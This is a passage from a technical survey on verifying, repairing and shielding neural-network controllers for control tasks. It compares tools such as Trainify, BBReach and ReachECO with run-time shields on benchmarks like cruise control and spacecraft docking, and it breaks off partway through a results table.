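| Task | Properties proved | Reward, cells | Reward, exact states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | reaches the hilltop; is faster than 0.02 whenever it is near position 0.2 | −112, −110 | −116, −111 |
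| Pendulum | angle stays within ±90° | −131 | −133 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | pole and cart stay within limits for n steps | 500 | 500 |
| B1 (two variables) | reaches the target; both variables stay within ±1.5 | −120, −117 | −120, −118 |
| B2 (two variables) | reaches the target; both variables stay within ±1.5 until then | −29, −27 | −26, −24 |
| Tora (cart with a rotating weight) | two variables stay within ±1.5 for n steps | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

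Training on cells therefore caused little or no loss of reward, with a small loss on B2. The program builds the graph outwards from the chosen starting cell, so each proof covers the trajectories that begin there.

Trainify proved all 16 combinations of network and property. For the networks trained on exact states, Jin and colleagues used Verisig 2.0, a reachability tool, which proved 8 of the 16. Verisig does not support the properties in six of the other cases. In the remaining two, simulations found real violations, so no correct tool could have proved the property. The simulations are better evidence for Trainify than the difference in proofs, because they found violations in 3 of the 16 cases with ordinary training and in none with Trainify.

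Network size hardly affects how long Trainify takes to run a check. For the mountain car's hilltop property, it took 26.8 seconds with two layers of 16 units and 29.1 seconds with two layers of 200, whereas Verisig's time rose from 45.5 seconds to over an hour. On B1 with the smaller network, Verisig proved arrival faster, in 4.6 seconds against Trainify's 89. Trainify's slowest task was the balanced pole, at 54 minutes per check. These figures are averages per round, and the paper does not report how many rounds or splits each task needed, so the total time is unknown.

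### A rival's measurements

*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) argues that Trainify makes too little use of a failed check. Trainify splits the cell where the property fails, but its reward does not discourage the bad action.

Reintrainer trains an ordinary network and uses each verification result to adjust the reward. If the action must be above 0 whenever x is positive, but the verifier can prove only that it is above −5, Reintrainer records a gap of 5. The penalty for a violation grows with this gap and with the violation's distance from the edge of the region where the rule applies. Reintrainer uses existing verifiers such as Marabou and Verisig, so it still depends on how well they handle ordinary networks.

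Yang and colleagues measured both tools on the six tasks, running Trainify with its original training settings:

| Task | Training steps, Reintrainer | Training steps, Trainify | Time, Reintrainer | Time, Trainify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 100,000 | 630,000 | 878 s | 443 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 75,000 | 180,000 | 192 s | 153 s |
| Pendulum | 17,000 | 800,000 | 809 s | 5,923 s |
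| B1 | 38,000 | 77,000 | 84 s | 304 s |
| B2 | 48,000 | 14,000 | 140 s | 25 s |
| Tora, 3 layers of 100 | 9,600 | 140,000 | 491 s | 716 s |
| Tora, 3 layers of 200 | 9,600 | 150,000 | 751 s | 797 s |

Trainify needed more training steps in six of the seven cases, and 47 times as many for the pendulum. The extra steps matter much less than they would on a real robot, which wears with use, because Trainify already requires a model of the system and can simulate them. It also took less computing time in three cases.

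Yang and colleagues also report that Trainify's final networks violate the required property on the mountain car, the balanced pole and both versions of Tora. For the first two, they used different properties from the original paper. One of theirs forbids the car to accelerate left while moving right at high speed at the bottom of the valley. Trainify should not stop until it has proved the properties it was given, so either the loop ended early or it was checking something else, but Yang and colleagues do not say which. On Tora, their result contradicts the original paper, which reports proofs of the same ±1.5 limits for networks of the same two sizes. Those proofs cover only n steps, which might explain the difference.

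Yang and colleagues also criticize Trainify's code, which they say checks each property with hard-coded conditions and does not read ACTL formulas. If so, anyone with a new property would have to program the check themselves.

### Following boxes through the cells

Tian and colleagues use cell-based networks without building a graph. Their tool, BBReach, follows a set of starting states for a fixed number of steps, like the white-box tools of the previous section. It stores the set as a list of boxes, and at each step it does the following:

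1. Split every box along the borders of the cells, so that each piece lies in one cell.
2. Query the network once for each piece.
3. Compute a box around the states that the piece can reach under this action.
4. Merge neighbouring boxes.

Suppose the cells are 0.1 wide and the current box has x₁ from 0.15 to 0.25 and x₂ from 0.15 to 0.3. The box overlaps four cells, so BBReach cuts it into four pieces. One piece has x₁ from 0.15 to 0.2 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.3. If the network's action there is 0.5, the plant follows ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁³, ẋ₂ = 0.5. After 0.1 seconds, x₁ lies between 0.172 and 0.232 and x₂ between 0.25 and 0.35. The action is exact, so all of the error comes from enclosing the solution of these equations.

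Without step 4, the number of boxes would grow rapidly, since each new box may overlap several cells. BBReach merges two boxes if one contains the other, or if they nearly line up and either overlap or almost touch. For example, with a tolerance of 0.02, it merges the (x₁, x₂) boxes [0.08, 0.16] × [0.3, 0.4] and [0.17, 0.25] × [0.32, 0.42]. The merged box also contains the narrow gap between them, so merging adds a little over-approximation. In tests on four of the tasks, merging kept the number of boxes small and stable.

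The soundness theorem states that the computed set for each moment up to the time limit contains every state the system can reach at that moment. The proof is by induction over the control steps. Each step holds because splitting loses no states, each piece has a single action, the plant solver encloses every trajectory from the piece, and merging only makes boxes larger. The theorem does not cover behavior after the time limit.

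### Twenty-eight networks

Tian and colleagues tested BBReach on seven reach-avoid tasks with two to six state variables. They trained four networks per task, two with tanh units and two with ReLUs. Adding the abstraction layer lengthened training by less than eight seconds and left the rewards about the same.

BBReach verified all 28 networks. POLAR verified 24 of the corresponding ordinary networks and Verisig 2.0 verified 11, although Verisig does not handle ReLUs and could attempt only 14. A selection of the times for tanh networks, with every tool on one processor core, shows how they depend on network size:

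| Task | State variables | Hidden layers | BBReach | POLAR | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 2 of 20 units | 45.7 s | 17 s | 45 s |
| B1 | 2 | 3 of 100 units | 42.8 s | 125 s | 413 s |
| B2 | 2 | 3 of 100 units | 10.8 s | unfinished | unfinished |
| B5 | 3 | 4 of 200 units | 8.2 s | 157 s | 1,443 s |
| Tora | 4 | 3 of 20 units | 133.2 s | 45 s | 69 s |
| Tora | 4 | 4 of 100 units | 112.3 s | unfinished | unfinished |
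| Cruise control | 6 | 3 of 20 units | 15.4 s | 84 s | 113 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 4 of 100 units | 15.2 s | 677 s | 2,617 s |

Larger networks slow down the other two tools but not BBReach. On one core, BBReach was up to 45 times faster than POLAR, but POLAR was faster on 7 of the 24 networks that it verified. Tian and colleagues also report a 182-fold speed-up for BBReach on 20 cores over POLAR on one.

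The computed sets differed in tightness mainly on B2 and Tora. On Tora, Verisig's bound on the action reached 10⁷ before the tool stopped, while the simulated trajectories behaved normally. On four of the other tasks, all three tools computed sets that almost coincided with the simulated trajectories.

BBReach works only on networks with an abstraction layer, while POLAR and Verisig were tested on networks without one. Tian and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by using the same architecture and training algorithm for both kinds and requiring the best reward from each. They also started training with small weights, because Verisig's error grows when the weights are large. Because the networks still differed, the results show that training on cells and then using BBReach is an easier route to a proof than ordinary training followed by POLAR or Verisig, but not that BBReach is the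 better tool for a given network. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary network trained to be easy to verify, such as the set-trained navigation controller in ARCH-COMP.

Small starting sets also make some proofs quicker. On the two tasks with three variables, the starting box is only 0.02 wide in each direction and the cells are 0.1 or 0.2 wide, so the whole box may fit inside one cell and need only one query. On B1, however, the starting box is 0.1 wide and the cells are 0.02 wide, so BBReach has to split the box into at least 25 pieces at the first step.

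### Cheap checks without built-in safety

Sun and Shoukry build their graph before training the network, and weight projection keeps every trained network within the safe partitions. Rounding the state does not ensure this. In the running example, training could produce the action −0.3 in the cell from 2.5 to 3, which leads to states between 2.825 and 3.6 and so possibly into the obstacle. This can be detected only by checking the network after training, and every retrained network needs a new check.

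In return, the graph takes much less computation, because it needs only one successor box per cell instead of one for every combination of cell and controller partition. In the first workspace of Sun and Shoukry's experiments, that would be 552 boxes instead of 88,320. The designer can also use deep networks without listing their linear regions.

A network that receives only the current cell as input applies the same action throughout that cell. Feedback within the cell can bring the next states much closer together than a constant action can, so proving the same property with a cell-based network may take many more cells.

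The action also jumps at the borders between cells. In the table of half-width cells above, it changes from −1.2 to −1.5 at x = 2.5, so a tiny sensor error there can change the action by 0.3, while the same error inside a cell has no effect. When Jin and colleagues added random noise to the state in simulation, the reward fell more slowly for Trainify's networks than for ordinary ones, as long as the noise was moderate. That result is an average over many states, but a safety proof would have to consider the worst errors at the borders.

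A network that picks one action per cell is in effect a table, and symbolic control can compute such a table directly by working backwards from the goal or the obstacles. One reason to train a network instead is that it can use less memory. A table for a six-variable system can easily have a million entries, while the smaller tanh network for the cruise-control task has 1,121 trainable weights and biases.

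In *Correct-by-Design Synthesis of Neural Network Controllers*, a master's thesis from Delft, van der Velden (2020) aims to save memory. Small embedded computers often lack room for the tables that symbolic control produces. Existing tools compress the tables into binary decision diagrams (graphs that represent functions of zeros and ones), but even these can be large. Earlier researchers trained networks to copy finished tables, but the networks were about as large as the diagrams. Van der Velden suggests that a network trained only on the table cannot learn the system behaviour that explains the table's entries.

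The thesis therefore alternates between training the network by reinforcement learning on the system itself and verifying it on a finite-state abstraction. The abstraction uses the feedback refinement relation of Reissig and colleagues, under which a controller needs to know only the current cell. Van der Velden implemented the method in a tool called COSYNNC and used it to produce verified networks. The test systems were a rocket, a linear system with several inputs, a voltage converter and a unicycle.

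## Repairing a controller when the proof fails

A failed safety check shows where the system might enter the forbidden set, but the action that has to change may lie several steps earlier. In the cruise-control problem of Teuber and colleagues, p is the gap to the car in front in metres, v is the rate at which the gap changes, and full braking raises v by 100 per second. At p = 55 and v = −100, the gap shrinks by another 50 metres under full braking, so the car can still avoid a collision. If it doesn't brake for the next tenth of a second, the gap shrinks to 45 metres and a collision is certain. The collision happens 0.45 seconds later if the car still doesn't brake, or 0.68 seconds later if it brakes fully.

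The second state belongs to the losing set, the states from which no control can keep the system out of the forbidden set. Blocking the last action before the crash does not help, because by then every other action also leads to a crash.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) presents ReachECO, a program that traces a failed reachability analysis back to the actions that caused the failure and changes only those actions. It is named after engineering change orders, which are small corrections to a finished circuit.

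### Why retraining can break what worked

Fu and Li (2021) point out in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that changing even one weight in a network can alter its output for inputs far from the fault. Training the network further on the failures, which is the obvious way to repair it, carries this risk.

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, measured how often repairing a controller for some starting states breaks it for others, using an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe and the mountain car. They divided the starting states into small regions, verified as many as they could, and made random changes to the weights to repair the failing regions. This broke 9 of the 141 verified regions for the vehicle and 29 of 366 for the car. Their method, ISAR, rejects any change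 that makes a sampled run from a verified region fail. It broke none, but on the mountain car it repaired only 123 of the 523 failing regions, compared with 189 without this protection. A region counted as repaired if 100 sampled runs succeeded, which does not prove that every run from it will.

Repeated repair may also never finish. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies loops that alternate between finding a violation and removing it. It proves that these loops terminate for linear models and single ReLU units but can run forever for ReLU networks with unbounded input sets. It leaves open the usual case, a ReLU network with a bounded input set. *Neural control and certificate repair* (Yu, Zikelic and Henzinger, 2025) retrains both a controller and its certificate on unsafe behaviour that a monitor has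 recorded, which raised the proportion of safe runs in tests.

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, instead adds a small patch network that applies an affine correction on the faulty linear region and fades to zero just outside it. However, the designer must already know which outputs are wrong and what they should be, and for a controller, finding that out means looking several steps ahead. Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) do search over alternative controller behaviours in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, but their guarantee covers only the run in which the violation occurred.

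### Controllers made of lookup tables

ReachECO repairs controllers that apply one action throughout each cell, like the networks in the previous section. Kresse and colleagues use a type that Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, designed for FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable logic. Such a controller computes its action in four stages:

1. Compare each state variable with a list of thresholds and write a 1 for each threshold it reaches and a 0 for the others. With thresholds 1, 2 and 3, the state 2.7 becomes 110.
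2. Pass these bits through layers of lookup tables. Each table reads six bits and outputs one, using a stored answer for each of the 64 possible combinations.
3. For each control input, count the ones among the final bits assigned to it.
4. Look up the action that corresponds to this count.

The finished controller is a Boolean circuit, so it uses no multiplication and has no rounding error to bound. All states between the same thresholds produce the same bits, so the thresholds divide the state space into a grid of cells.

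A table of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so *Differentiable Weightless Neural Networks* (Bacellar, Susskind and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with an estimate based on the entries at all of the table's addresses. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train the tables and choose which bits each one reads. Kresse and Lampert's controllers performed about as well as ordinary networks on four of five simulated robots. On the fifth, a running robot called HalfCheetah, their median return was 7,500, compared with 11,500 for ordinary networks.

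The circuit also makes exact local repairs possible. A state variable lies in a given interval when it exceeds the lower threshold but not the upper one, so two of the existing bits are enough to test this. Combining the tests for all variables gives a guard that outputs 1 in one cell and 0 everywhere else. The repaired controller is

π′(x) = π(x) + Σ g_r(x) Δ_r,

where g_r is the guard of repaired cell r and Δ_r is a stored correction. The circuit adds the correction to the count from stage 3. Outside the repaired cells it adds zero, so the controller's output there stays the same bit for bit. Each threshold belongs to only one of the two neighbouring cells, so two corrections can never add up at a border, as the actions can in Sun and Shoukry's published switches.

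### Working back from a failure

ReachECO starts from a set of boxes and follows them forward in the same way as BBReach, the tool of Tian and colleagues. For each box, it bounds the states at the next decision and all the states in between. If the states in between may touch the forbidden set, or the states at the next decision may touch the part of the losing set found so far, the step fails and ReachECO looks for a different action.

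The new action must be safe, and every box it might lead to must also have a safe action, and so on until the end of the step that failed. If no such plan exists, the program goes back to the preceding box and searches for a plan that is one step longer.

In the cruise-control example, suppose the controller never brakes and full braking is the only alternative. For simplicity, follow the single state p = 55, v = −100 instead of a box. The gap falls to 45, 35, 25, 15 and 5 metres, and the cars collide after 0.55 seconds, during the sixth step. Braking from 5, 15 or 25 metres still causes a collision before that step ends, but braking from 35 metres postpones it just beyond. ReachECO accepts this repair, resumes the forward analysis and soon finds the postponed collision:

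| Gap at which full braking starts | Time of collision |
|---|---|
| never | 0.55 s |
| 35 m | 0.65 s |
| 45 m | 0.78 s |
| 55 m | none |

If the program has the whole losing set, it skips these intermediate repairs. It rejects the first action because it leaves a gap of 45 metres when stopping takes 50, and a search one step deep finds the solution.

When the losing set is not known in advance, the program starts with the forbidden set and adds any box from which every available action leads only to states already in the set. Sun and Shoukry find their unsafe cells by a similar backward calculation, but they do it for the whole grid before training. ReachECO does this calculation only in the regions where failures lead it.

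Plans for different failures can conflict, because two boxes in the same cell may need different actions. ReachECO therefore stores every safe plan it finds and passes them all to CP-SAT, a constraint solver. CP-SAT must choose one action per cell so that at least one stored plan for each failure remains intact. It searches for a solution close to the original controller and returns the best one found within 60 seconds. If there is no solution, ReachECO moves some of the conflicting repairs to earlier steps, where the boxes may lie in different cells.

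After each repair, the forward analysis resumes from the earliest step the change could affect. If the new boxes all lie within the previous ones, the system can never leave that set, and the proof holds for all time.

### What the theorems promise

When ReachECO returns a controller, the soundness theorem guarantees that no trajectory from the starting boxes enters the forbidden set within the stated number of steps, provided that ReachECO's bounds contain every true trajectory. If the program has also found a set that the system cannot leave, the guarantee covers any number of steps. In tasks with a goal, the guarantee ends when the system reaches the goal.

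The termination theorem assumes finite numbers of starting boxes, cells, alternative actions and time steps, and a solver that always finds a solution if one exists. Each time the proof fails, the program adds a requirement that the current controller violates, which rules that controller out. The program may later replace a requirement, but only with one that begins at the starting boxes, and it never drops requirements of that kind. There are finitely many controllers, so the process must end.

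However, the theorem gives no useful time limit. The cruise-control grid has 82 intervals for each of two variables, or 6,724 cells. Each cell has its original action and 11 alternatives, so there are up to 12⁶⁷²⁴ possible controllers.

By the completeness theorem, ReachECO is guaranteed to return a certified controller if two conditions hold. The first is that the search tries every action. The second is that some controller on the same grid would pass the safety checks from every starting box for the full number of steps, using the same bounds and the final losing set. A corollary relaxes the first condition, so that the search only has to try that controller's actions wherever they are needed.

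If ReachECO returns "unknown", it has traced a failure back to the starting boxes without finding a repair. Either it found no safe plan from one of these boxes, or the plans for several of them conflict. The original controller may still be safe, and even if it isn't, a safe one may exist. The search may have failed because the bounds were too loose, the cells too large or the list of alternative actions too short, or because the solver ran out of time.

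### Cruise control

Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers for the cruise-control problem. Over 1,000 test runs each, the controllers collided 12% to 33% of the time. The starting boxes covered about 96% of the states in which the cars are approaching each other, the gap is below a chosen limit, and a collision is still avoidable.

ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved each one safe for unlimited time. When the losing set was known, the repairs raised the mean reward from 2,434 to 3,861. Extra braking lowers the reward, which favours gentle control, but each collision subtracts 2,000 points and the repaired controllers had none.

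For gaps up to 30 metres, the time for repair and verification depended heavily on what the program knew about the losing set:

| Information or restriction | Time |
|---|---|
| Forbidden set only, no learning | 163 s |
| Losing set learned during the run | 29 s |
| Part of the losing set computed beforehand | 11 s |
| Losing set learned, full braking as the only alternative | 5 s |
| Exact losing set | 3 s |

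For gaps up to 100 metres, Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with other repair methods. The last column gives the average change in the action, on a scale where full braking is 1:

| Method | Knows the losing set | Certified | Time | States with a changed action | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| BBReach with retraining | yes | yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
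| NCubeV with retraining | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| NCubeV with REASSURE | yes | no | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, full braking only | no | yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| STLGym | no | no | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The comparison with BBReach is the fairest because both methods repaired the same kind of controller. Half of each retraining batch consisted of safe examples with their original actions, but retraining still changed the action in almost every state. Local patches avoid this side effect and were also about 12 times faster in this comparison.

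The NCubeV rows are harder to interpret. They concern ReLU networks, and the one that REASSURE repaired collided in only 12.7% of its runs before repair, so it needed less repair. Retraining with NCubeV changed the actions by the same average amount as ReachECO did, but in far more states. REASSURE made the smallest changes, but NCubeV does not support the patched network's architecture, so it is unknown whether the repair is complete.

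STLGym turns a temporal-logic requirement into a reward for further training, and it can be used without knowing the losing set. None of five runs of 200,000 extra training steps produced a controller that avoided every collision when started near the edge of the losing set.

### Spacecraft docking

The docking task uses the spacecraft model from ARCH-COMP, the verification competition, with a larger starting region of 70 to 120 metres along each axis. ReachECO certified each of the three controllers that Kresse and colleagues trained in 15 to 65 minutes. The computed sets took more than 850 one-second steps to reach the dock, and the proof shows that the spacecraft obeys the speed limit until then. The competition's own problem, in which the network is given and cannot be changed, remains unsolved.

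One controller needed no changes, and another needed changes in five cells. The third had broken the speed limit in about 24% of test runs from the starting region, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells. Those cells make up less than 0.001% of the grid, but the patch needs about 6,400 extra lookup tables, which nearly doubles the size of the circuit.

To find these repairs, the program used a hand-written backup controller to choose which alternative thrusts to try, instead of trying them all. The backup controller steers towards the dock at 0.15 metres per second.

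### A thousand clean runs and no proof

In the third task, a car has to steer past two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 random test runs without a collision, but the reachability analysis found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO obtained a certificate in 42 seconds by changing the controller in 39 of 40,000 cells. Most of its searches were one step deep, and the deepest were three.

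In the test runs, the car almost never entered some of the repaired cells. Kresse and colleagues consider it possible that the car reaches these cells in rare cases that the tests missed. It may also never reach them, in which case the analysis includes them only because its bounds are loose.

Neither the 1,000 clean test runs nor the failed proof shows whether the original controller was dangerous. The tests could have missed a small set of dangerous starting states, and the proof may have failed only because its bounds were too loose. Searching for a starting state that leads to a collision could confirm a fault, and tighter bounds could rule one out. The paper reports neither, so the repair is not evidence that the original controller was dangerous.

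The repair is worthwhile whether or not the car ever enters a repaired cell. A patch affects the car only if the car enters that cell, and the new action there is part of a plan that the program has proved safe.

### Where the search becomes too expensive

All three tasks have only two or four state variables. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more dimensions the most important challenge for future work, since both the forward analysis and the search for repairs require more computation as dimensions increase.

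Long searches are already a problem in two dimensions. For gaps up to 100 metres, some cruise-control repairs require plans of at least 11 steps. With 11 possible actions per step, there are up to 285 billion sequences to search, even before counting the boxes that each action can lead to. ReachECO could handle this case only with the exact losing set or with full braking as the sole alternative. Both require someone to know in advance how to keep the system safe, which is easy for a car that can brake but may not be for a new robot.

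Kresse and colleagues also derived separate motion bounds for each task. The cruise-control bounds use the formula for constant acceleration, the docking bounds use the exact solution of a linear system, and the car's bounds use its maximum speed between decisions. A new system needs its own bounds, and loose bounds cause unnecessary repairs or an "unknown" result.

### When a new obstacle appears

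A controller may also need repair because its surroundings have changed. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a controller that already has a barrier certificate. Unlike the certificates of Mandal and colleagues, this one proves only safety. It is a function B that is at most zero at every starting state and positive throughout the forbidden set. It also satisfies B(x′) ≤ λB(x), where x′ is the state after x and λ is a constant between 0 and 1, so B can never go from zero or below to positive.

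When a new obstacle appears, Lv and colleagues draw a box around it and keep the old controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, they first try to find a new certificate by changing only the output weights of an existing one. This is a linear program, like Sun and Shoukry's weight projection, but it changes the certificate rather than the controller. If that fails, they adjust the controller too, and as a last resort they retrain both inside the box. Finally, they check that the old and new certificates fit together wherever the system can enter or leave the box.

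They tested this on B1, B2, the mountain car and the pendulum, adding five obstacles one after another. The first three obstacles on each task gave 12 cases. New output weights were enough in 7 of them, and these repairs took 11 to 86 seconds, including verification. Only two cases needed local retraining. Retraining the whole controller and certificate failed to produce a proof within two hours in 9 of the 12.

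Lv and colleagues report an average speed-up of 17.3 times over global retraining in the only three cases where retraining succeeded. The individual speed-ups were about 22, 26 and 3.5 times. After all five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned on average 16.2% less reward than the original.

Repair depends on the size of the box. On the mountain car and the pendulum, repair failed when the box was 60% of its default size, possibly because the system entered it too late to avoid the obstacle. At 140%, the linear program and the adjustment of the controller both failed, and local retraining took 7 minutes on the mountain car and 14 on the pendulum.

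## Shields that correct the controller at run time

Unlike ReachECO, which builds its corrections into the controller permanently, a shield leaves the controller unchanged and checks each action just before the system carries it out. If the action could lead to a violation, the shield substitutes a safe one. The controller can then be any network, and the designer can retrain it without a new proof.

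### A game against the environment

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield by solving a game on a finite graph. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. A learner sets the valve once per second and tries to save energy, without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

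The construction has four steps:

1. Translate the safety rules into an automaton. Here it remembers how recently the valve changed.
2. Combine it with a finite abstraction of the tank. The product has 602 states.
3. Treat the product as a game in which the controller picks the valve setting and the environment picks any change in level that the abstraction permits. Find the winning region, which is the set of states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.
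4. For each winning state, store the actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

The stored actions account for future steps. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres and bring the tank to its limit. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because once closed, the valve must stay closed while up to 3 litres drain away.

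The shield can offer the learner only the allowed actions, or it can replace a forbidden action after the learner chooses it. With replacement, the designer has to decide what reward to assign to the forbidden action. A penalty discourages the action but doesn't guarantee that the final controller avoids it. If the learner instead receives the ordinary reward for the substitute, training doesn't discourage the forbidden action. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training in both cases.

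In their experiments, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training.

### The same calculation, enforced elsewhere

The winning region comes from the same backward calculation that Sun and Shoukry use to find safe cells. For a shield that stores actions for each cell q, the result is

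Allowed(q) = { a : every cell in Next(q, a) is safe }.

This is the formula for P_safe(q) with an action a in place of the controller partition P. Sun and Shoukry enforce the resulting constraint once, in the network's weights, while a shield enforces it on the network's output at every step.

How many safe actions a shield blocks still depends on whether the graph stores actions or feedback laws. In the running example, x⁺ = x + 0.1x² + u, the cell q₂ is [2, 3] and the obstacle lies above 3. A shield that checks a constant action for the whole cell has to allow for the worst state, x = 3, where the next state is 3.9 + u, so it allows only actions below −0.9 in q₂. At x = 2 it blocks u = −0.7, although the next state would be 1.7 and any action below 0.6 would avoid the obstacle.

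Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as the abstraction allows. A shield blocks an action if some system consistent with the graph could then reach a violation. Because the graph does not record where in q₂ the state is, the shield may block actions that are safe from the actual state.

The network in the worked projection example was safe on q₂ before the projection, but this shield would still override it from x = 2 to about 2.58, more than half the cell. Smaller cells reduce these unnecessary overrides. Cutting q₂ in half raises the limit in the lower half to −0.125, so the shield overrides the network only between x = 2.5 and about 2.58.

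The safe partitions could also serve as a shield. In q₂, the shield would only have to clip the network's output to the range P₁ allows, from −0.5x − 0.2 to −0.4x. The designer could then use a deep network without projecting its weights. For the first workspace in the 2021 experiments, recording which of the 160 partitions are safe in each of the 552 cells takes 88,320 bits, or 11 kilobytes. The shield would still block −0.7 at x = 2, where P₁ allows −1.2 to −0.8.

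### Shields on fine grids

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) build grid-based shields for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. In their main example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing. Every tenth of a second, the player decides whether to hit the ball, but a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The ball loses a random share of its speed at each bounce.

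Computing the edges of the graph rigorously is slow, so Brorholt and colleagues simulate the system from evenly spaced points in each cell and draw edges only to the cells that these simulations reach. The resulting graph is an under-approximation that may lack real transitions, so there is no proof that the shield is safe. They tested each shield with an agent that picks actions at random, because a trained agent might rarely take an action that the shield has to correct.

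| Cell width | Cells | How the edges were found | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 900,000 | 2 points per axis | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 900,000 | 4 points per axis | 2 min 14 s | no violation in a million runs |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | 4 points per axis | 19 min | no violation in a million runs |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | JuliaReach | 41 h | proved safe |

A million runs without a failure imply, with 99% confidence, that fewer than about 5 runs in a million fail. JuliaReach, the reachability tool from the ARCH-COMP competition, took 130 times as long and needed the finer grid. At a width of 0.02, it could not show that a safe strategy exists.

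A test on a voltage converter shows that sampling too few points can hide a grid that is too coarse. With cells of width 0.05 and two sample points per axis, the program produced a shield that passed every test run. With three or four points per axis, it found more transitions and concluded that the starting state was unsafe. It had produced the first shield only because the graph was missing some of these transitions.

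Such grids also take up memory. With two possible actions, a table for 3.6 million cells needs at least 0.9 megabytes, which is a lot for a small embedded controller. Neighbouring cells usually allow the same actions, so *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) merges them into larger boxes and stores the result as a decision tree that compares one state variable with a threshold at each branch. The tree allows exactly the same actions as the table. The designer also specifies how the tool should treat states outside the grid. If leaving the grid counts as unsafe, the shield for the ball forbids hits that would push the ball's speed beyond the grid's range.

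A change of coordinates can reduce the number of cells needed. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) notes that a grid poorly matched to the motion produces many extra transitions and an overly cautious shield. For example, an object on a circular orbit crosses square cells at changing angles, but in polar coordinates its radius stays in one interval. For some systems, a simple grid in the new coordinates yields a safe strategy when no grid in the original coordinates does.

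Recent work makes shields easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that automatically generates the model of a grid world, computes the shield once before training, and masks unsafe actions at each step. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) computes a shield from data using a cautious backward calculation. The shield works with any learner, but its guarantee is probabilistic.

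### Checking only the current state

A grid-based shield prepares an answer for every cell, including those the system never visits. Model predictive shielding, which Bastani (2019) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, checks only the situation at hand. It requires a backup controller and a set of states from which that controller provably stays safe forever. A state is recoverable if the backup controller can bring the system safely into this set within N steps. At each step, the shield does the following:

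1. Compute the next state under the learned action.
2. Simulate the backup controller from there for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches the safe set without a violation, carry out the learned action. Otherwise, carry out the backup controller's action.

The next state is recoverable in both cases, so by induction the system stays safe for unlimited time.

In the cruise-control problem, full braking can serve as the backup. Suppose the gap is 65 metres and shrinks by 100 metres per second. If the car coasts for a tenth of a second, 55 metres remain. In the simulation, braking then takes 50 metres, so the shield lets the car coast. At a gap of 55 metres, coasting would leave only 45 metres and the simulation ends in a collision, so the shield brakes at once.

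Each real step requires up to N simulated steps. If the simulation takes too long, the shield can safely stop it and use the backup action. A new obstacle requires no new graph, because the simulation can check the current map. The method assumes that the robot knows where the obstacles are and that the model is exact and free of randomness. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) allows random disturbances, and its guarantee holds with high probability.

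Bastani tested the shield on a cart that has to move to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians of upright, with N = 100. He trained the controller on runs of 200 steps. On runs of that length, it was safe without the shield and earned more reward than with it. On runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited without the shield were safe, while the shielded version stayed safe throughout. The proof for the safe set requires polynomial equations, so Bastani replaced the cart-pole equations, which are not polynomial, with a polynomial approximation. He acknowledges that the formal guarantee does not hold in that case.

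The backup controller also determines how much the system can achieve. Bastani's backup has one part that balances the pole near a resting position and a trained part that brings the system back to it. Without the trained part, the shield kept the cart in states that the balancing part could already handle, so the cart hardly moved. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a backup controller that ignores the task often hinders progress. They use a planner to find safe recovery actions that also earn reward, and the network learns from these plans. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that all these versions still need a description of the safe states.

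### What a shield does to learning

A shield costs less performance if it is active during training. Brorholt and colleagues trained a simulated car to follow another one as closely as possible without crashing. In one version, the learner could choose only safe actions from the start. In the others, they added the shield after training and varied how it picked among the safe substitutes:

| Shield | Cost (lower is better) | Corrections |
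|---|---|---|
| Added later, random substitute | 11,371 | 13.5 |
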